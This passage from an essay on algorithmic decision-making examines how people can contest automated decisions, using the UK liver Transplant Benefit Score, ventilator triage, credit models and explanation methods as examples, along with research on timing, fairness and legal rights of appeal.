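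Wider appeals make sense for decisions to remove a ventilator because staff know when the next assessment is due. On the first day, they can tell a patient's daughter that they will reassess her mother in 48 hours, and what would have to improve for her to keep the ventilator. The daughter then has two days to respond without making any other patient wait. She can ask questions and point out, for example, that her mother's kidneys have been weak for years and are no worse now.

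New York never put its ventilator guidelines into effect during the COVID-19 pandemic, which Strosberg says left hospitals "in legal limbo", although his local hospital never ran out of ventilators. A family that had read the published rules would not have known whether doctors were following them. It's also uncertain how well the rules would have worked. *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which simulated the rules on real patients, concludes that researchers still need to find out how many patients given a reallocated ventilator would survive.

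### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

NHS Blood and Transplant manages organ donation in the UK. Until 2018, it usually offered a donated liver first to the local transplant centre, which chose its sickest suitable patient. Since 20 March 2018, a computer has ranked most adults on the national waiting list by their Transplant Benefit Score whenever someone dies in a way that meets the brain-stem criteria and can donate a liver. (Livers from people who die after their heart stops still go to a centre, which picks the recipient.)

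The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with this particular liver than without a transplant, but counts only the next five years. Let *S<sub>T</sub>*(*t*) be the predicted chance that she is alive after *t* years if she gets the liver, and *S<sub>W</sub>*(*t*) the chance if she stays on the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation to hospitals before the launch, defines the score as the area between these two curves:

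TBS = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>5</sup> [*S<sub>T</sub>*(*t*) − *S<sub>W</sub>*(*t*)] d*t*

Each curve comes from a standard statistical model of survival, *S*(*t*) = *S*<sub>0</sub>(*t*)<sup>exp(*β*·*x*)</sup>, where *S*<sub>0</sub> is a baseline curve, *x* is the data on the patient and donor, and *β* is the weight of each item. A higher *β*·*x* makes the curve fall faster. The scheme has separate pairs of curves for people with and without liver cancer. At launch it used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. It now uses 16 and six, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

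The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and her surgeon has 45 minutes to accept. If he declines, the offer goes to the next patient. The computer also randomly reserves about one liver in ten for patients with certain rarer conditions and ranks those patients by waiting time. Even someone who knew the whole formula and everybody's data could not be sure who would get the next liver.

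The five-year limit has a large effect on younger adults. Take two invented patients:

| Expected years of life | Patient aged 28 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with the transplant | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Next five years, without it | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| **Gain that the score counts** | **1.0** | **2.0** |
| Whole life, with the transplant | 35 | 14 |
| Whole life, without it | 6 | 3 |
| **Gain over a whole life** | **29** | **11** |

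The UK's liver matching algorithm can give a liver to an older patient even when a younger one would gain far more from it. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues note in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group warned about this in 2015. The algorithm counts survival only over five years, a limit the designers chose because they lacked data on longer survival. Narayanan and colleagues add that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so expected survival with a transplant hardly affects the ranking, and the score mainly measures how soon someone would die without one.

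There is a case for ranking the 62-year-old higher, since that patient is in more immediate danger. But a young patient who read the name "transplant benefit" would reasonably expect the score to favour her.

### What patients were told

According to PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced*, people on the liver transplant waiting list in 2018 could expect a letter about the new scheme. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease. NHS Blood and Transplant also published the list of factors used in the calculation. But in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations complained that the weight of each factor was still unclear and asked for independent experts to review the calculation.

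Sarah Meredith's experience shows how little the general notice had achieved. Narayanan and colleagues summarise a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation, which reported that Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, found out about the score by accident and that her liver doctors knew very little about it. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. No doctor could override the score, and she could not appeal. She eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. By entering different data, she could see how someone her age would score.

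Since 2011, a national panel has considered appeals for patients who fall outside the normal criteria for joining the transplant list. Only clinicians can submit them. The panel received 149 appeals in its first ten years and approved 128. For the most urgent patients, the other transplant centres have to respond within 12 hours. A successful appeal puts a patient on the list but does not raise her ranking. The panel is good evidence that doctors can review an individual case quickly even when the patient may die within days, so the lack of an appeal over ranking was a choice.

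### Cancer that appeared to prolong life

The worst known fault in the score concerned patients with liver cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added a tumour to the data of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. The tumour made an offer of a liver less likely, because the model predicted that people would survive longer without a transplant if they had cancer. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a break for COVID-19, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score. They were 58 per cent more likely than patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill.

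The probable cause is that the designers fitted the two models to different groups of patients, using 660 for the cancer model and 3,859 for the other. If the patients with cancer were younger or had healthier livers, as Narayanan and colleagues suggest, each model could predict survival well within its own group but still produce nonsensical comparisons between patients in different groups. Ticking the box for cancer could then have moved a patient with a failing liver into a model built on people with healthier livers.

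A list of the main reasons for a patient's low score would probably not have revealed this, but a counterfactual explanation would have if she had asked what her score would be without the tumour. She would have learned that she would rank higher if she were healthier, which would have looked wrong to anyone. A counterfactual hid the mistake in Leah Brandt's credit file, but it works well here because the fault is in the rule and the patient knows what a sensible answer would be.

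NHS Blood and Transplant had already noticed part of the problem. Its May 2020 paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, records that the organisation's monitoring committee was worried about how few offers cancer patients were getting, and that its advisory group agreed in November 2019 to investigate. Staff recalculated the weights with newer data, but doctors thought the results looked right only for patients with cancer, so the work continued. The new weights took effect on 4 October 2022, almost three years after the group agreed to investigate. In May 2023, the organisation also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

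In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. Several of them helped to develop or run the scheme, and the change to national sharing may account for part of the improvement. Later results are less clear. Before 2018, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year.

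An official review recommended much larger changes in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft, supports proposals to stop using age as an unadjusted factor, consider quality of life, and give patients a tool for calculating their own priority. The charity also wants the draft's proposed appeal over ranking introduced immediately, but says people must be able to see and understand their score before an appeal can work. It complains that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the doctors who had exposed the cancer problem, would help lead the next stage.

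### Substitutes for individual notice

When a hospital has no time to give notice of a proposed decision, it can still provide information at other times or to other people, and each method protects a different group.

Rules published in advance help people who can still act on them. A liver patient's hospital has to update her data at least every three months. If it sent her a copy each time, she could notice a wrong diagnosis or an old blood result months before she missed an offer because of it. Her score changes with the donor, so the hospital couldn't give her a fixed one, but it could show how she would rank for a few typical livers. American kidney patients can already do something similar. The US system uses only four facts (age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant) to estimate how long each adult would live after a transplant, and anyone can enter these in a public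 calculator.

As with the home-care formula, checking the data is a better defence against cheating than keeping the rule secret. In 2012, investigators in Germany discovered that some doctors had falsified data to move their own patients up the waiting list for liver transplants. Nobody could have hidden the rule from these doctors, because they needed it to treat patients properly.

*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, a survey of public attitudes, found that participants valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency in a decision-maker more than interpretability. However, people can only tell whether a score is accurate and impartial if someone outside the organisation can test it, as Attia and colleagues did.

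Simulating a new rule protects the groups that would lose under it, because they can object before it starts. Ajay Israni and colleagues (2014), in *New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys in the United States and Possible Effect on Patient Outcomes*, simulated who would get kidneys under a policy due to begin that December. They expected the median life of a transplanted kidney to rise from 8.82 to 9.07 years. Adults under 50, people with blood group B and people who are hard to match because of their antibodies would get more transplants. Transplants would fall by 4.1 per cent for patients aged 50 to 64 and by 2.7 per cent for those over 64. The designers had earlier dropped a proposal to rank people by the years of life they would gain, after objections that it would take too many kidneys from older patients.

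The British designers also ran simulations, using 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013 and 629 donors. NHS Blood and Transplant gave hospitals these results:

| How livers go to patients | Died or became too ill | Years of life, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 93 | 4,581 |
| To those who would die soonest without one | 48 | 5,187 |
| To those who would live longest with one | 95 | 4,779 |
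| By transplant benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by benefit prevented no more deaths than ranking by need alone and added only 75 years of life, or 1.4 per cent. This was an early sign that the first curve contributed little. But the figures are totals, so a 28-year-old or a cancer patient could not tell from them how similar patients would fare. The same presentation gave three full examples, and the highest score, 764, belonged to a cancer patient. Hospitals could easily have concluded that the scheme would treat people with cancer well.

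Simulations and the debate over them take time. Narayanan and colleagues note that the American kidney policy took a decade to develop, during which a far worse system stayed in use. Patients who died in those years might have preferred a quicker reform with less consultation. A committee could limit the delay by setting a deadline and by publishing results for each age group and diagnosis along with the totals.

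An explanation to the clinician can protect a patient who is unconscious or has no time to read, but only if the clinician can spot a bad recommendation. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), asked 457 clinicians to diagnose described cases of acute breathing failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73 per cent. A reasonably good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with highlighting, a difference that could have been chance. Clinicians mostly failed to notice that the biased model was using irrelevant features, even when the highlighting pointed to them.

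In organ allocation, relying on the clinician also leaves patients unprotected when the score wrongly ranks them low. The message about an available liver goes to the surgeon treating the patient at the top of the list. He can refuse the organ if it would be wrong for her. The surgeon of a patient wrongly ranked fortieth gets no message, so he has nothing to question. He would need a regular report on where his patients rank and which of them have gone unusually long without an offer.

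Reviewing decisions afterwards protects future patients and those still waiting. It can also catch technical faults that neither patients nor doctors would recognise. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which affected how many patients appeared on the list of named offers. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change eight days later. A patient missing from the list that week would have had no reason to suspect a fault, because most patients go weeks without an offer.

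### When the patient has died

A patient who has died can't contest a triage or allocation decision, and none of the three purposes of an explanation that Wachter and co-authors listed in 2017 applies to her. Explaining the decision after her death would therefore be worthless if the only aim were to help the person affected.

When a patient dies waiting for an organ, her family may still need to know what happened. Suppose Meera Nair, 34, dies after 14 months on the liver list. Her brother has the same inherited disease and may need a transplant himself. If he learns that the hospital had been submitting five-month-old blood results, he can check that it keeps his own up to date. If he learns that the score ranked her low because of her age, he can ask his doctors early about other options, such as a living donor.

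The law gives him limited help. The GDPR does not cover information about the dead, so the right of access that Jonas Weber could use ends when the patient dies. In England, the person who administers Nair's estate can apply for her health records under a 1990 law, as can anyone who may have a legal claim because of her death. But those records may not show where she ranked for each liver. Hospitals must also tell families about serious safety incidents, but only unintended or unexpected ones. If the software gave her a low score as its designers intended, a hospital could say there had been no incident.

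An explanation can also establish who was responsible. Nair might have died because her hospital sent old data, because the formula gave her too low a score, or because her surgeons turned down livers on her behalf. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, patients who received offers by name between 2018 and 2025 had a median of two offers, and one patient was offered 34 livers. Surgeons often have good reasons to decline, since a damaged liver can kill the recipient. Even so, a family may be wrong to blame the algorithm, and a hospital may be blaming it to hide its own mistake.

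To settle this, investigators need the data the computer used that day, the version of the formula and a list of every offer and refusal. They can't reconstruct the ranking from today's calculator, because the weights changed in 2022 and each score depended on a particular donor. The organisation therefore has to save these records when it makes the decision, even if nobody has time to read them until later. It should also leave out anything that would identify the liver's recipient, who did nothing wrong and may have been just as close to death.

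One death rarely proves that a rule is bad. In the 2013 figures, there were about half as many donors as patients, so some people would have died under any ranking, and each of their families could truthfully say that a different formula might have saved their relative. Reviewers therefore have to compare groups, as Attia and colleagues did with cancer patients. Families can help them choose which groups to compare. If the families of several young patients report the same long wait without an offer, a committee has a reason to examine age before there are enough deaths for a statistical test.

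A later correction can sometimes help people whom the old rule harmed. American hospitals used to estimate kidney function with a formula that adjusted for race and made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so some of these patients started building up waiting time too late. The US transplant network banned the formula in 2022 and, from January 2023, required hospitals to tell their kidney patients about the change and identify those who should get time back. By March 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had regained waiting time, gaining an average of about two years, the Associated Press reported. Many moved up the list, and some got a kidney soon afterwards. The correction came too late for patients who had died waiting. It would have come even later for the others if doctors had stopped asking why the formula gave those results.

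## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Most people who believe that software has judged them wrongly have to make the case themselves, and the explanation they receive may contain little that helps them do so. American kidney patients who had lost waiting time were an exception. They got it back without having to prove anything, because the transplant network told hospitals to find them.

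### Broad and narrow definitions

Many researchers treat contestability as a property of a whole system. Marco Almada argues in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019) that a right to human intervention depends on designers planning for it from the start. Henrietta Lyons, Eduardo Velloso and Tim Miller, in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), examined submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics. The respondents disagreed about what contestability involves, but saw it as a protection for individuals, similar to the ways people challenge human decisions. Kars Alfrink and colleagues, in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), describe it as using the possibility of human intervention to protect against "fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate, and unjust algorithmic decision-making".

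On the broadest of these accounts, an appeal, an audit and a citizens' panel can all make a system more contestable. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability more narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked, which includes having it reviewed, corrected or run again. The paper treats whether anyone should use the system at all as a separate question, because it calls for different information. A bank's overall error rate may help to justify its model, but a refused applicant can't learn anything about her own file from it.

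How much information a person needs depends on what they are asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and their definition requires only the first. A patient might get a review by showing that her form contradicts her medical records, even if nobody yet knows which is right.

The narrow definition makes it easier to test whether a particular explanation is useful. But it treats deadlines and reviewers as background conditions, so the decision about Finch's care would be as contestable in June, after her right to appeal has expired, as it was in April. Whether she can get her care back depends on the procedure as well as the information.

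### Recourse and contestation

Suppose a university's software wrongly flags Ines Moreau's essay as written by a chatbot, and the university fails her. Recourse would mean learning how to pass next time, perhaps by varying the length of her sentences, but even if that worked, the fail might stay on her record. To contest the decision, she would have to show that she wrote this essay, for example with dated drafts.

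*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which assumes that the decision was right, from contestation, which starts from the possibility that it was wrong. The two therefore need different information. Huang and Grote point out that advice is useful only if it concerns something a person can change, but most of the factors a decision-maker must not use, such as race or age, are ones the person can't change. A single counterfactual explanation will therefore seldom serve both recourse and contestation.

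### Why an explanation may not show a mistake

Freiesleben and colleagues compare what a lender does with what it ought to do by its own standards. Ideally, it would lend to exactly the applicants who will repay. It can't know in advance who they are, so the best it can do is lend when *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *p*(*x*) is the true chance that someone with characteristics *x* will repay and *τ* is the lender's cut-off. In practice, it lends when its model's estimate, *p̂*(*x̃*), exceeds *τ*, where *x̃* is the data the lender has on file for the applicant.

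A refusal can be wrong because the file is wrong (*x̃* differs from *x*), because the model's estimate is wrong (*p̂* differs from *p*), or because the lender never considered something important about the applicant. A standard explanation describes how *p̂* would change if *x̃* were slightly different. It doesn't include *x* or *p*, so the applicant needs her own idea of what a correct decision would be.

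A counterfactual explanation can point to a mistake without showing that the applicant was wrongly refused. Suppose a lender's cut-off is a 50 per cent chance of repaying. An applicant's true chance is 20 per cent and the model estimates 40, so the lender refuses her and tells her that it would have approved her with slightly more savings. Someone with those savings has a true chance of 27 per cent, but the model estimates 54, so the lender approves them. The applicant objects that such a small difference should not matter. She is right that the lender made a mistake, but the mistake was approving the other person, whose true chance is also below the cut-off. The numbers follow a counterexample that Freiesleben and colleagues use to prove this point.

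The researchers also found this odd behaviour in a real model, a decision tree they trained on 1,000 German loan records. It refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved her for 1,382. This is excellent advice if she wants the loan, since she need only ask for 38 marks more. If she wants to challenge the refusal, it shows that something is wrong with the model in cases close to hers, but not that she would have repaid. The researchers had set no limit on the tree's growth, and it was right about only 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent. A competent lender would not use such a model, but a better one could have the same fault in fewer cases.

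Another common method, LIME, makes many small changes to a person's data, records how the model's estimate responds, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula can reveal an error in the model that doesn't make the decision wrong. For example, it might show that a higher income counts against a loan applicant. Suppose that as her income rises, the model's estimate of her chance of repaying falls from 30 to 28 per cent, while her true chance rises from 20 to 22 per cent. The model is wrong about the direction and the amounts, but the lender is still right to refuse her at either income because all four figures are below the cut-off.

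A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that are enough to produce the result almost every time. In the German data, a simpler tree refused all 83 past applicants who had a certain current-account status and wanted more than 31 months to repay. Suppose an applicant believes that good savings should be enough to get a long loan. Ten of the 83 had good savings, so if she is right, the lender should have approved those ten. If she is one of the other 73, though, she has learned nothing about her own refusal.

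Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a conflict of this kind can reveal only an error somewhere nearby, which is too strong for an applicant who is one of the ten. If the savings rule is correct and she meets it, the lender was wrong to refuse her. But she could have proved that with her bank statement and the refusal letter, so the Anchors explanation added nothing.

Discrimination is an exception. If a man learns from a truthful counterfactual that the lender would have approved him as a woman, he doesn't have to show that he would have repaid. The Finnish borrower learned something very similar. Huang and Grote argue that such a counterfactual can be grounds for a challenge even if sex was not the main reason for the refusal and a smaller change would also have led to approval.

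A person may struggle to get the counterfactual she needs to contest a decision. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her if both were. Three protected characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. The operator usually chooses which counterfactual to send, and it has little reason to pick one that would help her sue. Even trained readers may struggle to use the explanations they receive. The legal experts in *The explanation dialogues*, nine of whom completed its questionnaire, found standard explanations of a credit decision hard to understand and lacking in information.

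The two 2026 papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing a decision, while Huang and Grote ask what would justify reviewing one. The 38-mark oddity is a good enough reason for a loan officer to read the applicant's file, but not to grant her the loan.

### Evidence that a decision was wrong

#### When equally good models disagree

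Lenders usually make many choices when training a model, some of them arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. If two models are each wrong about 20 of the same 100 applicants but share only 10 of those mistakes, their predictions differ for 20 people.

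In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured how often similarly accurate models give different predictions for the same person. They used records of American defendants and whether police arrested them again. A model that was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for more than 17 per cent of people. Across all models within that margin, the choice of model could change the prediction for 44 per cent of people.

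Suppose Leah Brandt's bank replaces its scorecard with a machine-learning model. It trains 20 models in the same way, finds them about equally accurate, and picks one at random to make its decisions. That model refuses all three of these applicants:

| Applicant | Models that approve | Models that refuse | Share of models that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed baker | 7 | 13 | At least 35% |
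| Recent graduate | 1 | 19 | At least 5% |
| Brandt, with another woman's late payment on file | 0 | 20 | At least 0% |

On the facts the bank considers, only one decision about the baker is correct. If the bank should refuse her, seven models are wrong, and if it should approve her, 13 are, so at least 35 per cent of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance of an error is at least as large as the share of models on the smaller side of the split. They recommend that operators tell people how much the models disagreed in their case.

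The 35 per cent is the chance that a model drawn at random would be wrong about the baker, but the bank has already drawn one and used it to refuse her. If she should have been refused, the decision was correct. The figure shows that her result depended heavily on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to look at her application and a weaker reason to give her the money.

How much the models disagree also matters. Their estimates for the baker might all lie between 47 and 53 per cent, which would make her a borderline case. Or they might range from 15 to 85 per cent because the bank has lent to too few bakers for its models to give reliable estimates. In the second case, a loan officer could learn far more from her accounts for the past three years than from any of the models.

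Agreement among the models proves much less than disagreement. All 20 models refuse Brandt because they use the same false record of a late payment, and the proof assumes that the data are correct. A bank that reviewed only the cases on which its models disagreed would never review her case.

#### Wrong data and missing facts

Brandt needs to see her file and then find out whether the model would have approved her with the correct data. If so, the bank can defend the refusal only by arguing that its own model is unreliable. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to test a limited number of "what if" cases on the model.

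According to a complaint by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a job applicant rejected by iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, applied again with the same details but a later date of birth and was offered an interview. The commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected older applicants, and the company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000. Few people can test a decision this way, because a lender or a welfare agency would notice a second application from the same person, and giving false details might be a crime.

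Huang and Grote also favour letting people ask the model several questions, since only applicants know what is unusual about their own lives. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He might never connect his disorder to the prediction, so they suggest that a case worker who knows the model and the field should help people choose their questions. The operator would have to limit the number of questions to protect its model and other people's data. For a plain mistake in the file, they agree that it is easier to show people their records and ask whether they are right.

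Yaojun's thalassaemia and Moreau's drafts are facts that the software never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence, and prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average when it has more information. The proof counts every mistake equally, which fits a cut-off of 50 per cent. A lender that demands a 90 per cent chance of repayment could refuse more good customers once it knows more about them, although it would also avoid some costly defaults. In practice there is no ideal model to weigh a folder of drafts, so a person has to judge them, and a clever cheat can forge them.

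The researchers acknowledge that all this would cost operators money and might expose trade secrets, but they argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to it, because its safeguards include the right to express one's point of view and its preamble calls for operators to minimise errors. The counterfactual-style explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case gives people less, because the operator can choose which changes to describe and leave out the revealing ones.

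### What a challenge requires, and when

A person can have good evidence and still fail, because nobody has the power to act on it or because the answer comes too late. For Finch, whose nurse wrongly recorded that she can dress herself, a successful challenge requires five things:

| What she needs | In her case | Available before the decision takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The data used | The answers the nurse recorded | Yes, from 4 February |
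| The rule or reason | The formula, and the three points she did not get for dressing | Yes, the formula from 2 January and the reason from 5 February |
| Evidence of error | A doctor's letter, or her daughter's account of an ordinary morning | Partly, because patterns across many patients appear only later |
| A reviewer with authority | An official who can change the score and keep the aide coming | Yes, if the agency has appointed one |
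| Time | Enough days to collect the evidence and get an answer | Only if the agency holds the decision or continues her care during an appeal |

Collecting the evidence usually takes longest, and Finch cannot start until she knows what the nurse wrote. If the agency sends her the form with its notice on 1 March, she has 14 days. If the nurse hands her a copy on 4 February, she has 39 days, and the agency doesn't have to delay its decision. But she may not know then that the box for dressing will decide her case, unless the agency has also published the formula.

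The reviewer also has to be able to repeat the decision, which requires the version of the formula used at the time, as it does when reviewing a death on the liver transplant waiting list. Landau and colleagues recommend that government systems be able to produce the same output from the same inputs when someone challenges a decision.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that lawmakers have concentrated on giving people reasons for decisions. He describes four other ways a challenge can fail: the person can't check the reasons, has nowhere to take her evidence, faces a reviewer with no clear standards, or wins but nothing is corrected. He proposes letting people test a system with altered inputs before they have to sue.

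Stewart also collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. In the finished cases, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 out of 109, and people who obtained none succeeded in one out of 11. Evidence alone does not explain a gap this large. Stewart coded a case as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim, which people with strong cases are more likely to do. A judge who dismisses a weak case early also prevents the plaintiff from getting evidence, so losing may cause the lack of access as well as result from it. Stewart coded all the cases himself, and he presents the result as a diagnosis of where challenges fail, without claiming that access causes success.

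Six of the cases show that even full evidence may not help a plaintiff win. These plaintiffs sued online platforms and could examine the algorithms thoroughly, but they lost because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from much liability for what their users post.

### Experiments on timing and fairness

In the best-known experiment on when people should be heard, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set 179 undergraduates a target for drawing up class timetables (*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, 1990). Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided on the target. Others could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it less fair, but still fairer than those who never spoke did.

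The experiment supports asking people before deciding, but it doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of influence, because the students who spoke later could not change the target. An appeal to an official who can restore a patient's care might seem much fairer than comments that nobody can act on. The experiment also suggests that an early hearing is not enough. If Finch's agency has made up its mind by 1 March, her reply is like the comments of the students who spoke too late, even though it comes before the decision takes effect.

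Even pointless comments raised the ratings, which is a concern for anyone who judges a procedure by how fair people perceive it to be. A company could invite suspended drivers to explain themselves, ignore every reply, and still improve its drivers' opinion of it.

Na Du, Jacob Haspiel and colleagues tested the timing of explanations in *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019). In a driving simulator, 32 people used an automated car that explained its actions beforehand, explained them afterwards, gave no explanation, or explained what it intended and let the driver approve or reject it. Explanations given before the car acted were associated with higher trust in the car and a stronger preference for it, but made no difference to anxiety or mental workload. They may have helped because a driver who hears that the car is about to brake can prepare. Someone who reads that a bank is about to refuse her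 has different concerns, and trust may be the wrong aim if the bank is mistaken.

In a larger study, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a loan scenario and varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations improved people's views of how fairly the lender had informed them, and the chance to contest improved their views of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Both kinds of perceived fairness contributed to people's overall judgment of fairness, so an explanation is a poor substitute for an appeal. The study varied the stakes of the loan but not when the explanation came.

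Henrietta Lyons, Senuri Wijenayake and colleagues found in *What's the Appeal?* (2022) that people choosing between review processes preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. This fits the previous study if people care more about having a human listen to them than about having one supervise the software. But these preferences conflict, since a reviewer who listens to everyone takes longer.

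Offering an appeal doesn't always make people feel better treated. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several designs for appealing against the removal of social media content in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020). Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. Many participants used their appeals to object to the platform's rules or to automation itself, which a review of a single post cannot change.

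All these experiments measured opinions or preferences, usually about imaginary or minor decisions. None tested whether people overturn more wrong decisions when they receive the same evidence before an irreversible effect rather than after it. The argument for giving people evidence early therefore rests mainly on the fact that a person can't use evidence she doesn't yet have, with some support from how people judge fairness.

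### A right to contest

American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on checking whole systems through impact assessments and audits. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions, based on the same due process tradition as *Goldberg*, and would extend it to private companies. This right can correct mistakes and unjust results in single cases. It can also make decisions more consistent, because an operator that has to answer challenges has a reason to apply its rules the same way to everyone.

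Existing procedures for contesting a decision differ in whether the law sets exact steps or a general standard, and in whether it gives people only a process or also a right to a particular result. The GDPR gives people a right to contest but leaves most of the procedure to the operator. The US Fair Credit Billing Act is much more exact. A customer who finds a wrong charge on her credit card statement has 60 days to dispute it in writing, and the card company must settle the matter within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Meanwhile, she doesn't have to pay the disputed amount, and the company may not report her as late for withholding it.

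US copyright law also sets exact steps, but in a different order. When a copyright owner complains about a video, the website normally takes it down and then tells the person who posted it. If she objects, the website puts it back after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. A singer who posts a video to advertise Saturday's concert could follow every step correctly and still not get it back until after the concert. The cardholder's dispute may take six times as long, but she is better off because she keeps her money until it ends.

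The main objection to an individual right is that the people who use it will often be those who need it least. Landau and colleagues note that people with low incomes find it especially hard to contest government decisions, because many can't pay a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and the paperwork takes time away from work or children.

Appeals can even increase the number of mistakes, as Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* points out. Suppose software grades 1,000 students and gives 50 of them a mark that is too low. Sixty students appeal, most of them from wealthy families. Reviewers correct the ten marks that were too low, but they also raise 15 marks that were right because the students' parents argue well. There are now 55 wrong marks instead of 50, and 40 students who didn't appeal still have marks that are too low.

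This is a good argument against relying only on appeals, but a weaker argument against allowing them. The university could give every student her marked paper and the marking rules without being asked, and have reviewers assess appeals without knowing who wrote them or who hired a lawyer. As with Medicare denials, it would also have to check a sample of the marks that nobody appealed.

Individual challenges also do little to fix a fault in the system. If grading software marks down anyone who writes in a regional dialect, a student who wins her appeal gets a better mark, but the software still marks down the next student who writes in that dialect. Schmude and colleagues interviewed experts who thought collective action, such as a class action, was more effective against such patterns, though they believed EU law had not sufficiently explored it. One warned that institutions that offered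 proper explanations and appeals would be "submerged" by requests.

Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor how many people challenge a system and why, because a high rate may mean that they should redesign the system or stop using it. A low rate doesn't show that the system works well, because few people will challenge a system that gives them no reasons or makes them fear the consequences of losing, however often it is wrong.

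Psyche proposes a right of appeal against the whole system's performance, and *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for affected people to have a right to contest it as a group. A patients' organisation with such a right could have challenged how the liver score treated cancer patients without waiting for one of them to work out what had happened to her. But a group challenge can take years and, like an audit, may miss a mistake on one patient's form.

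## Weighing earlier explanation against delay

A patient can correct a wrong tick on her own form much faster than a group can challenge the whole system, but only if she learns of the tick before her care ends. Waiting for her reply costs the agency money, and most patients who get a letter will have nothing to correct. The argument for explaining irreversible decisions first has five premises:

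1. An explanation protects a person by enabling her to get a mistake corrected.
2. A correction that comes after an irreversible effect fails.
3. The operator can give specific reasons before the effect.
4. People can use those reasons in time.
5. The delay costs less than the harm it avoids.

### What explanations are for

Several philosophers argue that explanations do more than help correct mistakes, so an explanation can have value even when it comes too late to correct anything. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to represent her interests to people with power over her and to pursue those interests under their rules. People need this ability to influence what the rules are, to plan their lives around them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. It matters most in institutions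 that people cannot avoid.

Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., saw the city dismiss colleagues after a secret statistical model rated them poorly. She asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. An answer would have come too late to save her colleagues' jobs, but it could have helped the remaining teachers plan their work or argue for a better measure.

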